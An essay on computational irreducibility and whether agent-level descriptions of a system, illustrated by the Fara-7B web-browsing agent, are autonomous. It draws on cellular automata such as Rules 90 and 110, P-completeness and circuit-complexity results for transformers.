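# Computational irreducibility and the autonomy of agent-level descriptions

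## Two descriptions of one system, and what autonomy would mean

A low-level description of a system gives its complete state and the rule that updates it. An agent-level description of the same system gives its goals, beliefs and choices. Philosophers of mind and science have long discussed how the two are related. The theory of computation is also relevant, through the idea of computational irreducibility, a term coined by the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome with substantially less computation than running the process. Some systems seem to be irreducible at the level of their parts and yet easy to predict from their goals. One can take that gap as a sign that agents are something real over and above the mechanism, or only as a sign that predictors with limited computing power need to talk of agents.

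Fara-7B (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) shows the gap well. It is a small language model (a neural network that produces text) that Microsoft released as an agent for operating a web browser. Suppose a user asks it to book the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on a certain Friday.

At the low level, the system consists of about seven billion numbers, called weights, and a fixed sequence of matrix operations that combine them with the current input. The input contains the request, everything the agent has written and done so far, and the three most recent screenshots of the browser. The operations produce a short text containing a "thought" about the state of the page, followed by an action, such as a left click at specific screen coordinates. The browser carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the process repeats. Fares and airlines appear in this description only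 as numbers.

At the agent level, the system wants a cheap ticket, believes that a certain fare is the lowest, and chooses it. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will search for that Friday, compare prices and pick the lowest. Anyone who also knows that its developers trained it to stop before a purchase or any other binding step can predict that it will hand control back to the user before paying. Such a goal-level prediction takes a few seconds to make, but it doesn't specify which pixel the agent will click.

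Researchers who test such agents already work with descriptions of this kind. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025), for example, uses a language model to write airline-booking tasks that another model should fail at a chosen rate. The designing model can vary the number of passengers, the number of permitted actions and the booking strategy ("cheapest", "earliest arrival" or both), and it has no access to any model's weights.

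Goal-level predictions take little computation, but they can be wrong. In *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of the traces that browsing agents leave behind, every agent finished every task on mock flight, shopping and forum pages, typically within three minutes. On the 300 harder tasks of *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the two best agents succeeded 62.3% of the time, so the forecast "it will do what the user asked" would have failed more than one time in three. Flight tasks on live websites are harder still. When Awadallah and colleagues had larger models attempt them to generate training data, their checks confirmed success in 3% of attempts, or 11% with a hosted browser service, and most of the other runs ended partway with an error.

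### Rules, universal machines and running time

The claim that the low-level route takes a lot of computation rests on a few ideas from computer science, which are simplest to see in a cellular automaton. This is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, each following the same rule about its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* explains it with a row of students. A student wears a hat in the next class if exactly one of the two classmates beside her wears one now. If only one student, in the middle of a long row, wears a hat at first, and each class is written below the last, a pattern of triangles nested within triangles appears that would be hard to guess from the rule. The rule and a record of who is wearing a hat give a complete low-level description of the system.

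Some automata can do far more than draw triangles. In the 1930s Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of instructions. He then introduced a universal machine, which can compute whatever any such machine can compute by taking a description of that machine as part of its input (*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces the passage). An ordinary computer is also universal, apart from its limited memory. Matthew Cook proved that even a very simple automaton, Rule 110, is universal. It has the same row of two-state cells as the hat rule and a slightly different table of instructions.

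Universality brings a limit on prediction. The halting problem is to find one general method that correctly tells, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Turing showed that no such method exists. Suppose there were one, called H. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then loops forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about that case. Mathematicians call a question undecidable when no general method can answer it in all cases. Many individual programs are still easy to settle, and the theorem depends on unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so it eventually either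 stops or repeats itself, and an observer with enough time could find out which.

Most questions about prediction concern how much computation it takes, which is usually measured by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Big-O notation records the rate of growth and ignores constant factors. Finding the lowest of n fares means checking each one once, which takes O(n) steps. Comparing every fare with every other takes O(n²) steps, so ten times as many fares require about a hundred times the work. Trying every combination of n items takes O(2ⁿ) steps, and each additional item doubles the work. With 300 items, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

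Running the hat rule for t classes means filling in a triangle of about t² seats, but there is a shortcut for finding whether the student x places from the middle has a hat on in class t. If t + x is odd, she has none. If it is even, we write (t + x)/2 in binary above t, with their last digits aligned. She has a hat on exactly when every 1 in the upper number is above a 1 in the lower. The work grows with the number of binary digits in t, which is O(log t). For the millionth class, that means checking twenty digits instead of filling in about a trillion seats. An irreducible process would have no such shortcut.

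A neural network like the one in Fara-7B works by forward passes. The software splits the input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of text about the length of a short word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists go through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by blocks of weights and lets the lists at different positions influence one another. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one, with high-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. This forward pass yields one token. The software then appends that token to the input and runs another pass to get the next, so a text of n tokens takes n passes, each of which has to wait for the one before.

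The successful flight runs in Awadallah and colleagues' training data averaged 21 to 25 browser actions. If each action came with a thought of, for illustration, 50 tokens, a run would take more than a thousand passes over seven billion weights, or several trillion multiplications. Predicting the run from the weights would also require knowing what the airline's website will send back, because each new screenshot enters the next pass.

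### Two kinds of autonomy

Everyone in this debate can accept that the agent is made only of the network, its software and the browser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which at any moment depends on the dust and debris that compose it, but not on any particular grains. A person can also understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics. Philosophers speak of emergence when a higher level depends on a lower one and is also in some way autonomous from it. They usually describe the dependence as supervenience, which means roughly that two systems cannot differ at the higher level without also differing at the lower.

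"Autonomous" has two senses. A description has epistemic autonomy if some class of predictors or explainers cannot do without it. It has ontological autonomy if it captures structure that exists regardless of who is looking or what they can compute. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates the ontological sense with a transit strike. (Weak emergence is his term for system-level facts that follow from the low-level facts but can be derived only by simulation.) The strike puts so many cars on the road that everyone gets stuck in traffic and arrives at the office late. The histories of the individual cars together explain the delay. But they leave out that everyone would still have been late if different cars had been on the road, because the density of traffic had passed a critical level.

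A jam can also arise by chance on an ordinary morning. A van stalls at one junction, a learner driver hesitates at the next, a delivery blocks a lane further on, and together the three hold-ups bring traffic to a standstill. A commuter who cannot follow hundreds of cars still has to speak of "the jam" to work out when she will arrive, so for her the description has epistemic autonomy. But although this jam looks the same as the other one to a passenger in a taxi, nothing at the level of traffic caused it. If the van had stalled a minute earlier or later, there might have been no jam at all.

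Both jams consist only of cars, so both kinds of autonomy are compatible with complete dependence on the lower level. Each kind can also occur without the other. The chance jam has epistemic autonomy for the commuter but no ontological autonomy. The strike jam keeps its ontological autonomy even for a being that could track every car and so had no practical need for the word "jam". Which of the two counts as emergence is disputed. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, takes emergence to combine material dependence with ontological and causal autonomy, and must then answer the rival view that it is at best epistemic.

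For the flight agent, epistemic autonomy would mean that people can't predict what it will do without thinking of it as wanting a cheap ticket. Ontological autonomy would mean that "wants a cheap ticket" refers to something in the system that would be there even if nobody tried to predict it.

### The argument, and three readings of "cannot"

With these terms in place, the argument from computational cost to the reality of agents is short.

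1. Predicting the system from its low-level description costs as much as running it.
2. Goal-level prediction is cheap.
3. A description that no predictor can replace is autonomous.

Therefore, agent-level descriptions are autonomous.

The first two premises, that one forecast takes a lot of computation and another takes little, do not yet show that the second is irreplaceable, as the third premise requires. A small statistical model fitted to the agent's past clicks, which mentions neither weights nor goals, might also take little computation. The forecasts also differ in content, since the weights yield every click and the goals yield, at best, the ticket. Someone who accepts the argument needs to add that no other kind of description would give the same forecast with a similar amount of computation. How strong this addition is, and which kind of autonomy it supports, depends on what "cannot"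 means in the claim that predictors cannot do without the agent level.

The claim may mean only that, as of 2026, nobody has a general method for predicting an agent's actions from its weights with less computation than running it takes. People may yet find one, so on this reading the conclusion holds for present-day predictors but could stop being true. Bedau argues, about emergence in general, that if a genius like Newton discovered a shortcut for some class of systems, this would change which properties we think are emergent but not which properties are emergent. A conclusion that doesn't depend on the current state of research requires the stronger claim that no shortcut exists.

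A stronger claim is that no physical device could predict the agent's next click without the agent-level description, because every device has limited time, memory and energy. Taken literally, this is false. The agent is itself a physical computer, and it does arrive at its next click. A copy of the weights on similar hardware, given the same screenshots and random draws, would arrive at it too, and faster hardware would do so sooner. The claim therefore has to be limited to forecasts that use far fewer resources than running the agent, or to forecasts that cover every request and website the agent might meet. Just 300 independent yes-or-no differences between web pages give more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the claim holds in this narrower form, every physically possible observer will always need the agent-level description. That is a very durable kind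 of epistemic autonomy, and some will feel that a need shared by every possible observer is no longer a fact about observers.

On the most demanding reading of autonomy, even a being with unlimited computing power could not do without the agent level. Bedau imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator" that works many orders of magnitude faster than any human. To predict a weakly emergent property, it would still have to work through the process step by step, though the answer might seem to us to come at once. Irreducibility would deny it a shortcut, but it could still forecast the outcome.

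The questions that running a system can't settle are undecidable ones. Wolfram Science, the online edition of Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, associates irreducibility with the ongoing behaviour of a process and undecidability with its final outcome after perhaps infinitely many steps. Azadi (2025) applies undecidability to agents in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*. He calls a system autonomous if it keeps internal states of its own, generates actions partly from its internal logic, and both reads from and writes to its environment. This is autonomy of a system, whereas the argument above concerns autonomy of a description. He then argues that any such system that can pursue arbitrary goals can act as a universal machine, so some questions about its future are undecidable. The proof lets the agent use its environment as the machine's unlimited tape. A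 booking agent limited to 50 steps, as in *WebArena-Pro*, has no such tape. It always stops, so running it settles what it does on a given website.

For an agent like that, whatever the unlimited being lacks without the agent level would have to be something other than the forecast. It might be the kind of fact that set the strike jam apart, which here is that the agent would have ended with the same ticket if the page had loaded a different advertisement or if its clicks had landed a few pixels to the left. A being that had computed only one run would know the ticket but not this fact. It could also compute the other runs and see that they all end with the same ticket. That leaves open whether it has done without the agent-level description or has rediscovered it.

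## What computational irreducibility says and what has been proved

The argument for the autonomy of agents needs the premise that predicting some systems from their low-level descriptions takes as much computation as running them. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram dates his formulation of this idea to 1984, and he published the reasoning in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). One can always find out what a physical system will do by simulating each step, but much of theoretical physics looks for something quicker, such as a formula that gives a planet's position on any date without tracing its orbit up to then. Wolfram argues that such a shortcut requires more sophisticated calculations than the system itself performs. But the computer doing the calculation is also a physical system, and some physical systems can act as universal computers. If, as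 Wolfram expects, no physical device can compute more than a universal computer, then no device can systematically predict such a system faster than it runs, and one has to simulate or observe it.

Wolfram was more tentative about how common irreducibility is. The known ways to build universal computers out of colliding spheres or chemical reactions were contrived, and he offered the claim that irreducibility is widespread in physics as a thesis. He also granted, at the end of the paper, that simpler computations may still answer some questions about an irreducible system. For example, a simpler computation might predict which ticket a browsing agent will choose even if its exact sequence of clicks is irreducible.

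### The claim and the principle

In the book, Wolfram says that predicting an irreducible system takes almost as many steps of computation as the system itself goes through. The "almost" is needed because a programmer can speed up any automaton by a fixed factor. Take a row of cells, each black or white, in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The colours of twelve adjacent cells determine the colours of the middle four cells four steps later. There are 4,096 ways to colour twelve cells, so a programmer can store all the answers in a table and then replace sixteen updates with one look-up. A table that jumps eight steps needs about 17 million entries. Wolfram points out that such a compound rule may save no real effort, because it is itself more complicated. Irreducibility is therefore the claim that, as the process gets longer, the computation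 needed to predict it grows about as fast as the computation needed to run it.

The book also contains a bolder thesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to Wolfram, there is an upper limit on how sophisticated a process can be as a computation, and almost all processes that are not obviously simple reach it, so they are equivalent in sophistication. The second claim is stronger than the first, and it implies that irreducibility is common. Wolfram writes that repetitive and nested patterns are always reducible, and that the principle implies that practically everything else is irreducible.

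The principle is a conjecture, and someone can reject it while accepting that irreducible processes exist. Wolfram describes it as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, and he grants that some aspect of it could turn out to be invalid. He bases it largely on the many simple programs whose behaviour he examined. Among them he found one class of systems that look complicated but are reducible, though he strongly suspects such systems are very rare. A single counterexample could not refute the principle, because "obviously simple" and "almost all" have no mathematical definition here. A browsing agent's clicks do not look obviously simple, so the principle would class the agent as irreducible, but we can be only as confident in that conclusion as we are in the principle.

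### Rule 90 and Rule 110

In the simplest automata, a cell and its two neighbours can form eight colour patterns, and the rule assigns the cell's next colour for each pattern. Reading these eight next colours as binary digits gives every rule a number from 0 to 255. The hat rule of the previous section is Rule 90. Rule 110 assigns the same next colour as Rule 90 for five of the eight patterns.

The shortcut for Rule 90, which compares binary digits, works because the pattern is Pascal's triangle with the even numbers left white. If each new cell were the sum of its left and right neighbours, the rows below a single 1 would be 1 1, 1 2 1, 1 3 3 1 and so on, with gaps between the numbers. The number at position 2k − t after t steps would be C(t,k), the number of ways to choose k things out of t, because it would equal the number of routes from the top to that position, and each route has t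 moves, k of them to the right. Rule 90 records only whether the sum is odd, so the cell is black exactly when C(t,k) is odd. After five steps, the cell at position −3 (k = 1) is black because C(5,1) = 5, and the cell at position −1 (k = 2) is white because C(5,2) = 10.

Squaring explains why the binary digits of 5 determine which of the numbers C(5,k), the coefficients of (1 + z)⁵, are odd. Squaring 1 + z gives 1 + 2z + z², which reduces to 1 + z² if only odd and even matter. Squaring again leaves 1 + z⁴. So (1 + z)⁵, which is (1 + z)⁴ times (1 + z), reduces to (1 + z⁴)(1 + z) = 1 + z + z⁴ + z⁵, and the black cells are those with k equal to 0, 1, 4 or 5. These are the sums that can be made from 4 and 1, the powers of two that add up to 5, using each at most once. In binary, 5 is 101. The cell at k = 001 is black because its single 1 lines up with a 1 in 101, while the cell at k = 010 is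 white because its single 1 lines up with a 0.

The same cancellation works from any starting row. After 2ᵐ steps, a cell is black if and only if exactly one of the two starting cells 2ᵐ places to its left and right was black. Since 1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six passes over the row produce row 1,000. For a pattern grown from one black cell, the binary test determines the state of a single cell almost at once, but writing out a whole row takes at least one operation per cell. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives O(n) for calculating the nth row directly and O(n²) for simulating every row up to it.

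In Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black (Cook 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Starting from one black cell, and writing 1 for black, the first rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. This update is not a sum, so it lacks the cancellation that helps with Rule 90, and nobody has found a general way to skip rows.

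Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal by showing that it can emulate cyclic tag systems, which can emulate any Turing machine. A cyclic tag system has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of other strings that it uses in rotation. At each step it deletes the first digit of its string and, if that digit was a 1, appends the current item on the list. Rule 110 can emulate such a system if its starting row has a suitable central pattern between two patterns that repeat forever. An emulation also needs a way to read the result from the row and to know when to read it. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), which tests a general definition of universality on Cook's proof, supplies these details.

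Universality is a property of the rule across all its possible starting rows. Under Rule 110, an all-white row stays white forever, so predicting it takes no work. Nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the pattern that grows from a single black cell, but universality doesn't rule one out, because Cook's construction uses specially built starting rows.

Even for those rows, irreducibility does not follow directly from universality. Wolfram reasons that a universal system can emulate any device built to outrun it, so a device that always succeeded would have to outrun itself. This argument omits the time the emulation takes. Suppose a predictor could find row T of Rule 110 in √T steps, and Rule 110 needed n³ steps to emulate n steps of the predictor. The emulated predictor would then take T^1.5 steps, which is longer than Rule 110 takes to reach row T, so there would be no contradiction. The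 argument rules out only predictors that would still be faster than Rule 110 when Rule 110 emulates them.

Some universal machines simulate other machines with very little slowdown. Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine with several tapes by more than a factor of about (log n)². They use the time hierarchy theorem, according to which machines can solve some problems in n²(log n)² steps but not in n² steps. Its proof resembles the halting problem argument in the previous section. One builds a program that runs a faster program within a time limit and then gives the opposite answer.

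Rule 110 has a larger slowdown, but it is polynomial, meaning the emulation takes at most some fixed power of the original running time. This is enough to prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that no shortcut as large as Rule 90's works for all the rows that Cook's construction uses. Suppose a method could find any cell of Rule 110 at step T in a number of steps that grows as a power of log T, as the binary test does for Rule 90. A computer could then use the emulation to finish any T-step computation in a number of steps that also grows as a power of log T, which would contradict the hierarchy theorem. Smaller shortcuts might still exist for all of these rows, and larger ones for particular rows.

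### Making the claim exact

Wolfram's wording does not specify which starting states irreducibility covers, how long a run it applies to, or how exact the forecast has to be. Researchers have made the idea precise in several ways that differ on all three points.

Undecidability concerns questions with no time limit. Rule 110 never halts, as *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) points out, so the halting problem has to be restated for it. One undecidable question is whether a structure that Cook labels F will ever appear, given the middle segment of the starting row. No algorithm answers this correctly for every segment, however much time it has. As with the halting problem, many individual segments may still be easy to settle, and a simulation can determine whether F appears within any fixed number of steps.

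An irreducible process can have a formula for its outcome, although irreducibility is also often taken to mean that no closed formula exists. Wolfram notes that one can always build some formula. A formula helps only if it is easy to evaluate, and some are not. In Rule 110, for example, if a, b and c are the left, middle and right cells, with black as 1 and white as 0, the middle cell becomes b + c − bc − abc. Substituting this expression into itself gives a formula for a cell any number of steps ahead. Variables appear seven times in the expression, so after ten substitutions without simplification they appear about 282 million times, whereas a simulation would need 100 updates.

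Impossibility proofs about formulas therefore always refer to a specified set of functions. In the 1820s mathematicians showed that no formula made of roots and ordinary arithmetic solves every equation of the fifth degree, yet a computer can quickly find the solutions to many digits. Even some chaotic processes have formulas. If the map that takes x to 4x(1 − x) starts at sin²θ, its value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). Each step doubles any error in θ, so a forecast a hundred steps ahead needs θ to more than a hundred binary digits. The process is hard to forecast because it requires such precise measurement, and the formula doesn't remove that difficulty.

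Zwirn and Delahaye come closest to the premise that predicting a system takes as much computation as running it. Their definition of irreducibility requires more than the absence of a faster method, because they want to capture the idea that a predictor has to follow roughly the same path as the automaton. Requiring exactly the same rows would be too strict, since someone could run an altered automaton whose rows differ slightly from the original's and correct the last row at the end, without saving any computation. They therefore call an automaton irreducible if every machine that can compute its nth row, for all n, produces on the way some data from which one can recover each earlier row in much less time than an average step of the simulation takes. They prove that no method for an irreducible automaton can beat the best simulation by more than a constant factor.

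They also rejected definitions based on how complicated a single row is. One such definition used the running time of the shortest program for the nth row. That program may differ for each n, whereas predicting an automaton requires one program that works for every n. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) relaxed the conditions further and separated two grades of irreducibility. A function is strongly irreducible if a computation has to follow the path for every n, and irreducible if it has to do so for infinitely many n. The weaker grade covers, for example, a function that equals 1 at every even n and copies the values of a strongly irreducible function at every odd n.

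This reading covers exact outcomes from one starting state, for all step numbers together. It cannot cover a single finite run because, as Zwirn and Delahaye observe, the fastest program for one finite result just prints it. No particular booking session could therefore be irreducible in their sense. Only an unlimited family of ever longer sessions could be, and a browsing agent with a step limit doesn't have one. The reading also leaves open whether coarser questions are easy. Zwirn cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found predictable properties in apparently irreducible automata once coarse-graining had removed the fine detail.

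Complexity theory can express computational irreducibility in terms of hard problems, and Wolfram's 1985 paper gives two kinds. The first concerns the fate of a universal two-colour automaton on N cells. It has at most 2ᴺ different rows, so simulating 2ᴺ steps always reveals its fate. Wolfram classes the general problem of finding this fate as PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in N. The second is whether any starting row produces a given string of cells after t steps. This problem is NP-complete in general. Checking a proposed starting row is quick, but there are exponentially many to try. A polynomial-time method for either problem would disprove a widely held but unproved conjecture.

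These hardness results concern exact answers on the worst inputs as the problem grows. Finding the fate of N cells can be hard because the run itself may be exponentially long. In the question about strings, each run is short, and the hard part is searching backwards for a start that would lead to the string. That result therefore implies little about whether someone who knows the starting state could forecast the outcome.

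### Predicting Rule 110 in parallel

When the starting row is known and the run is of moderate length, simulation is efficient by the usual standards. One processor needs about t² updates to find the value of a cell t steps ahead. With a processor for every cell, the simulation takes t steps, and the remaining question is whether more processors could shorten this drastically.

Many processors working at once can finish some tasks much faster than a single processor. To add up a million numbers, they can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish after twenty rounds. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of steps no larger than some power of log n, where n is the size of the input. According to Wolfram, predicting additive automata such as Rule 90 is in NC. The class P contains the problems that a single processor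 can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in NC is also in P. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are outside NC because their steps have to happen in order, but nobody has proved this.

A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it quickly in parallel. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P, so P would equal NC. The standard example is finding the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates from its inputs. Each level of gates depends on the level before, and it is hard to see how one could skip levels.

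Moore shows in *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* how to build such a circuit in an automaton. Each cell in a three-dimensional grid is either occupied or unoccupied, and it adopts the majority state among itself and its six neighbours. An unoccupied cell therefore needs four occupied neighbours to change. Rows of cells act as wires that carry signals. Where three wires meet, a central cell with two occupied neighbours acts as an AND gate, because it needs both incoming signals to reach four. A central cell with three occupied neighbours needs only one signal, so it acts as an OR gate. Any method that predicted this automaton quickly in parallel would evaluate circuits just as quickly. In one dimension the same voting rule is easy to predict, because a block of two or more equal cells never changes.

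Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved the corresponding result for Rule 110. Cook had shown that Rule 110 can emulate any Turing machine, but the known emulation took exponentially long. Neary and Woods showed that cyclic tag systems can emulate Turing machines in polynomial time. Any problem in P can therefore be translated into a question about the colour of a cell of Rule 110 after a polynomial number of steps.

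The theorem rules out large parallel speed-ups only if P differs from NC. If they are equal, every problem in P has a fast parallel method, including predicting Rule 110. Neary (2008) states in *Small universal Turing machines* that, for any model that emulates Turing machines in polynomial time, prediction exponentially faster than step-by-step simulation is impossible unless P = NC. Wolfram strongly suspects that Rules 30 and 110 fall outside NC, but says there is no known way to prove it.

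Even if P differs from NC, large speed-ups may still be possible. The theorem would rule out cutting t parallel steps to a power of log t, but not to √t, which for a million steps is a thousand. Moore mentions that researchers have found a speed-up of this intermediate kind for a model of how clusters grow as drifting particles stick to them, even though a version of that model is P-complete. The theorem also doesn't rule out a single processor finding the cell in far fewer than t² steps. And because it covers all starting rows together, it doesn't show how hard any particular row is to predict. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from the universality of Rule 110 that computing a cell's state requires simulating each step in sequence, "without shortcuts". The P-completeness of the problem doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

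### Lower bounds for natural processes

Nobody has proved that any particular natural process is irreducible in the sense of Zwirn and Delahaye. Their paper ends with a list of candidates that includes Rule 30, Rule 110, n! and 2ⁿ written in base 10. At least one of these, 2ⁿ, is reducible by their own theorem. A computer can reach 2ⁿ by repeated squaring, which takes roughly n log n steps with a fast method of multiplication. Writing out all the earlier powers takes about n² steps, because the ith power has about 0.3i digits. In his later paper, Zwirn uses 3ⁿ as an example of a function that can be computed without some of the intermediate values, and he names Rule 110 as a case he would like to prove. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) repeats that there is still no rigorous proof for Rule 110, or for Langton's ant, an automaton in which a marker moves over a grid and changes the colours of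 the squares it visits.

The definition assumes that a fastest algorithm exists, so Zwirn considers only functions that have one, up to a constant factor. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that certain artificial problems have no fastest algorithm, because every program that solves them is much slower than some other program that does. Researchers widely expect that natural problems don't behave this way, and Zwirn argues that simulating simple automata doesn't.

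The main obstacle is that a lower bound has to exclude every possible method, including those that nobody has thought of. Within a restricted class, one can sometimes check every method. Wolfram searched all Turing machines with up to four states and two colours, about four billion of them, and established that none speeds up certain computations that appear to need a number of steps exponential in the length of the input. A machine with five states might still do better. For unrestricted methods, the known results are very weak. For example, nobody has shown that any explicitly described problem in P needs a circuit with more than a small constant multiple of n AND, OR and NOT gates, where n is the length of the input. The theorem about universal Turing machines avoids this obstacle because its proof constructs the hard problem on purpose, so it doesn't help with processes found in nature.

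*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) proposes an axiomatic route to a conditional separation of P and NP, and its argument does not infer agency from computational hardness. But even an unconditional proof that P differs from NP would leave open whether P differs from NC, and so whether Rule 110 has a fast parallel method. Even less is known about single starting rows. No theorem proved so far rules out a general method for rows grown from one black cell that finds the millionth row of Rule 110 with a few million operations, instead of the half a trillion updates in a simulation.

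## What it costs to predict a neural network from its weights

As with Rule 110, it is easy to count the operations that running a neural network takes, and much harder to show that no method could get the same output with fewer. A dense network uses all its weights for every token. The software multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Running a dense network with 70 billion weights therefore takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for a text of 10,000 tokens. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could finish in under two seconds if it never had to wait for data. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so only those weights count.

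This figure leaves out attention, the part of each layer that lets one token's numbers draw on those of earlier tokens. The software compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the length of the text. In a network with 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers, a typical shape for this size, attention takes about 2.6 million operations for each earlier token. At 10,000 tokens, that adds about a fifth to the operations needed for the next one. At about 53,000 tokens, attention takes as many operations as all the weights. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of the longest text a real model can take in, and at that length attention would take nearly five times as many operations as the weights. An agent that keeps a long record of its own actions therefore needs more computation for each click than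 for the one before.

### One forward pass

A single forward pass involves a huge number of operations, but most of them can run in parallel. Within a layer, separate processors can work on every position in the text at once, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. To make this exact, theorists compare transformers, the kind of network behind Fara-7B and other language models, with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ lies inside NC, the class of problems with fast parallel algorithms.

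Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate a simplified transformer whose attention takes a plain average over the highest-scoring positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the proof method as building a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then connecting these circuits. Averaging n numbers requires majority gates. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has a fixed depth. Real language models use softmax attention, a weighted average over all positions. Later work extended the result to softmax attention, provided that the number of bits in each number grows no faster than log n.

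Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single pass at fixed precision stays within AC⁰, a smaller class that has no majority gates. AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a string has more 1s than 0s if the string may be of any length, so a fixed-precision transformer cannot do this in one pass, whatever its weights.

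A single pass thus contains no long chain of steps that a predictor would have to follow, and anyone with enough processors could find the next token in a fixed number of rounds. These theorems are only about depth, though, and don't settle whether some method could find the token with far fewer total operations. A method that works for every possible network must, in the worst case, read nearly all the weights, because changing one it skipped might change the token. But it would need to read them only once per network, whereas generating 10,000 tokens uses them 10,000 times. Someone predicting one particular network can also study it in advance, and most known shortcuts depend on this.

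### Long runs

When an 80-layer transformer generates 10,000 tokens, it runs 800,000 layers in sequence, because each pass needs the token from the one before. A transformer can use these sequential steps by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it produces before its answer and reads back as input. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth and precision can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute if it first writes about T tokens. Each token can record the output of one gate, and later passes can look it up.

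They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel. A single layer was enough to learn its simplest form, finding whether a sum of bits is odd or even. Theorists conjecture that the other three tasks (composing permutations, repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating a circuit) require sequential steps. On these, networks without a chain of thought needed a great many layers or failed, while networks that used a chain of thought succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

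*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along the tape. To find the symbol the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the earlier movements to get the current position on the tape, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there. Transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

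Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Some transformer can therefore take a starting row, write a polynomial number of tokens, and finish with the colour of a given cell. A method that could predict that last token quickly in parallel, for every starting row, would imply that P equals NC. This is the strongest support that complexity theory gives to the premise that predicting a network takes as much computation as running it, and it has the same gaps as the argument for Rule 110. It also concerns weights that a mathematician chose for the purpose, in a slightly idealised transformer whose precision grows with the length of the text.

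Trained networks may behave much more simply. If someone asks a 70-billion-weight model to write the word "yes" 10,000 times, it will perform more than 10¹⁵ operations, yet anyone can predict the output. Surprising text of the same length would take just as many operations, so we can't use the operation count to determine whether a run is irreducible.

For an agent, the chain of dependence also runs through the environment, which makes prediction harder in two ways. First, what a website will send back cannot be predicted from the weights. Second, hard computation can take place outside the network. Suppose an agent writes a ten-line program that runs Rule 110 for a billion steps, waits for the result, and clicks one button if a certain cell is black and another if it is white. The network might run only a few hundred passes, yet predicting its click is as hard as predicting the cell. An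 agent's behaviour can therefore be irreducible even if every pass and every text that its network produces would be easy to forecast.

### Finite networks and the lookup table

Kolaitis and Sengupta list proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, which would make some questions about their behaviour undecidable. These proofs all rely on the network being able to generate text without limit. A real network has a maximum input length, and Li and colleagues define it as a function that maps each sequence of tokens up to that length to a next token. Such a function has finitely many inputs, so no question about its outputs is undecidable.

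Consider a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000 tokens. It always picks the highest-scoring token, and when the window is full, the software drops the oldest token. The next token then depends only on the contents of the window, which can be filled in 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, ways. Like any machine with finitely many states, the model must stop or start repeating itself within about that many steps, so a long enough simulation would show whether it ever stops. If the software picks tokens at random, solving a finite but enormous set of linear equations would give the probability that the model stops.

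The same reasoning shows that a predictor could in principle replace the network with a table that lists the next token for each of the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows. Nobody could store a table that large, and for a window of 256,000 tokens the exponent would be about 1.2 million. Filling in the table would also take one forward pass per entry, so the network would still have to be run beforehand.

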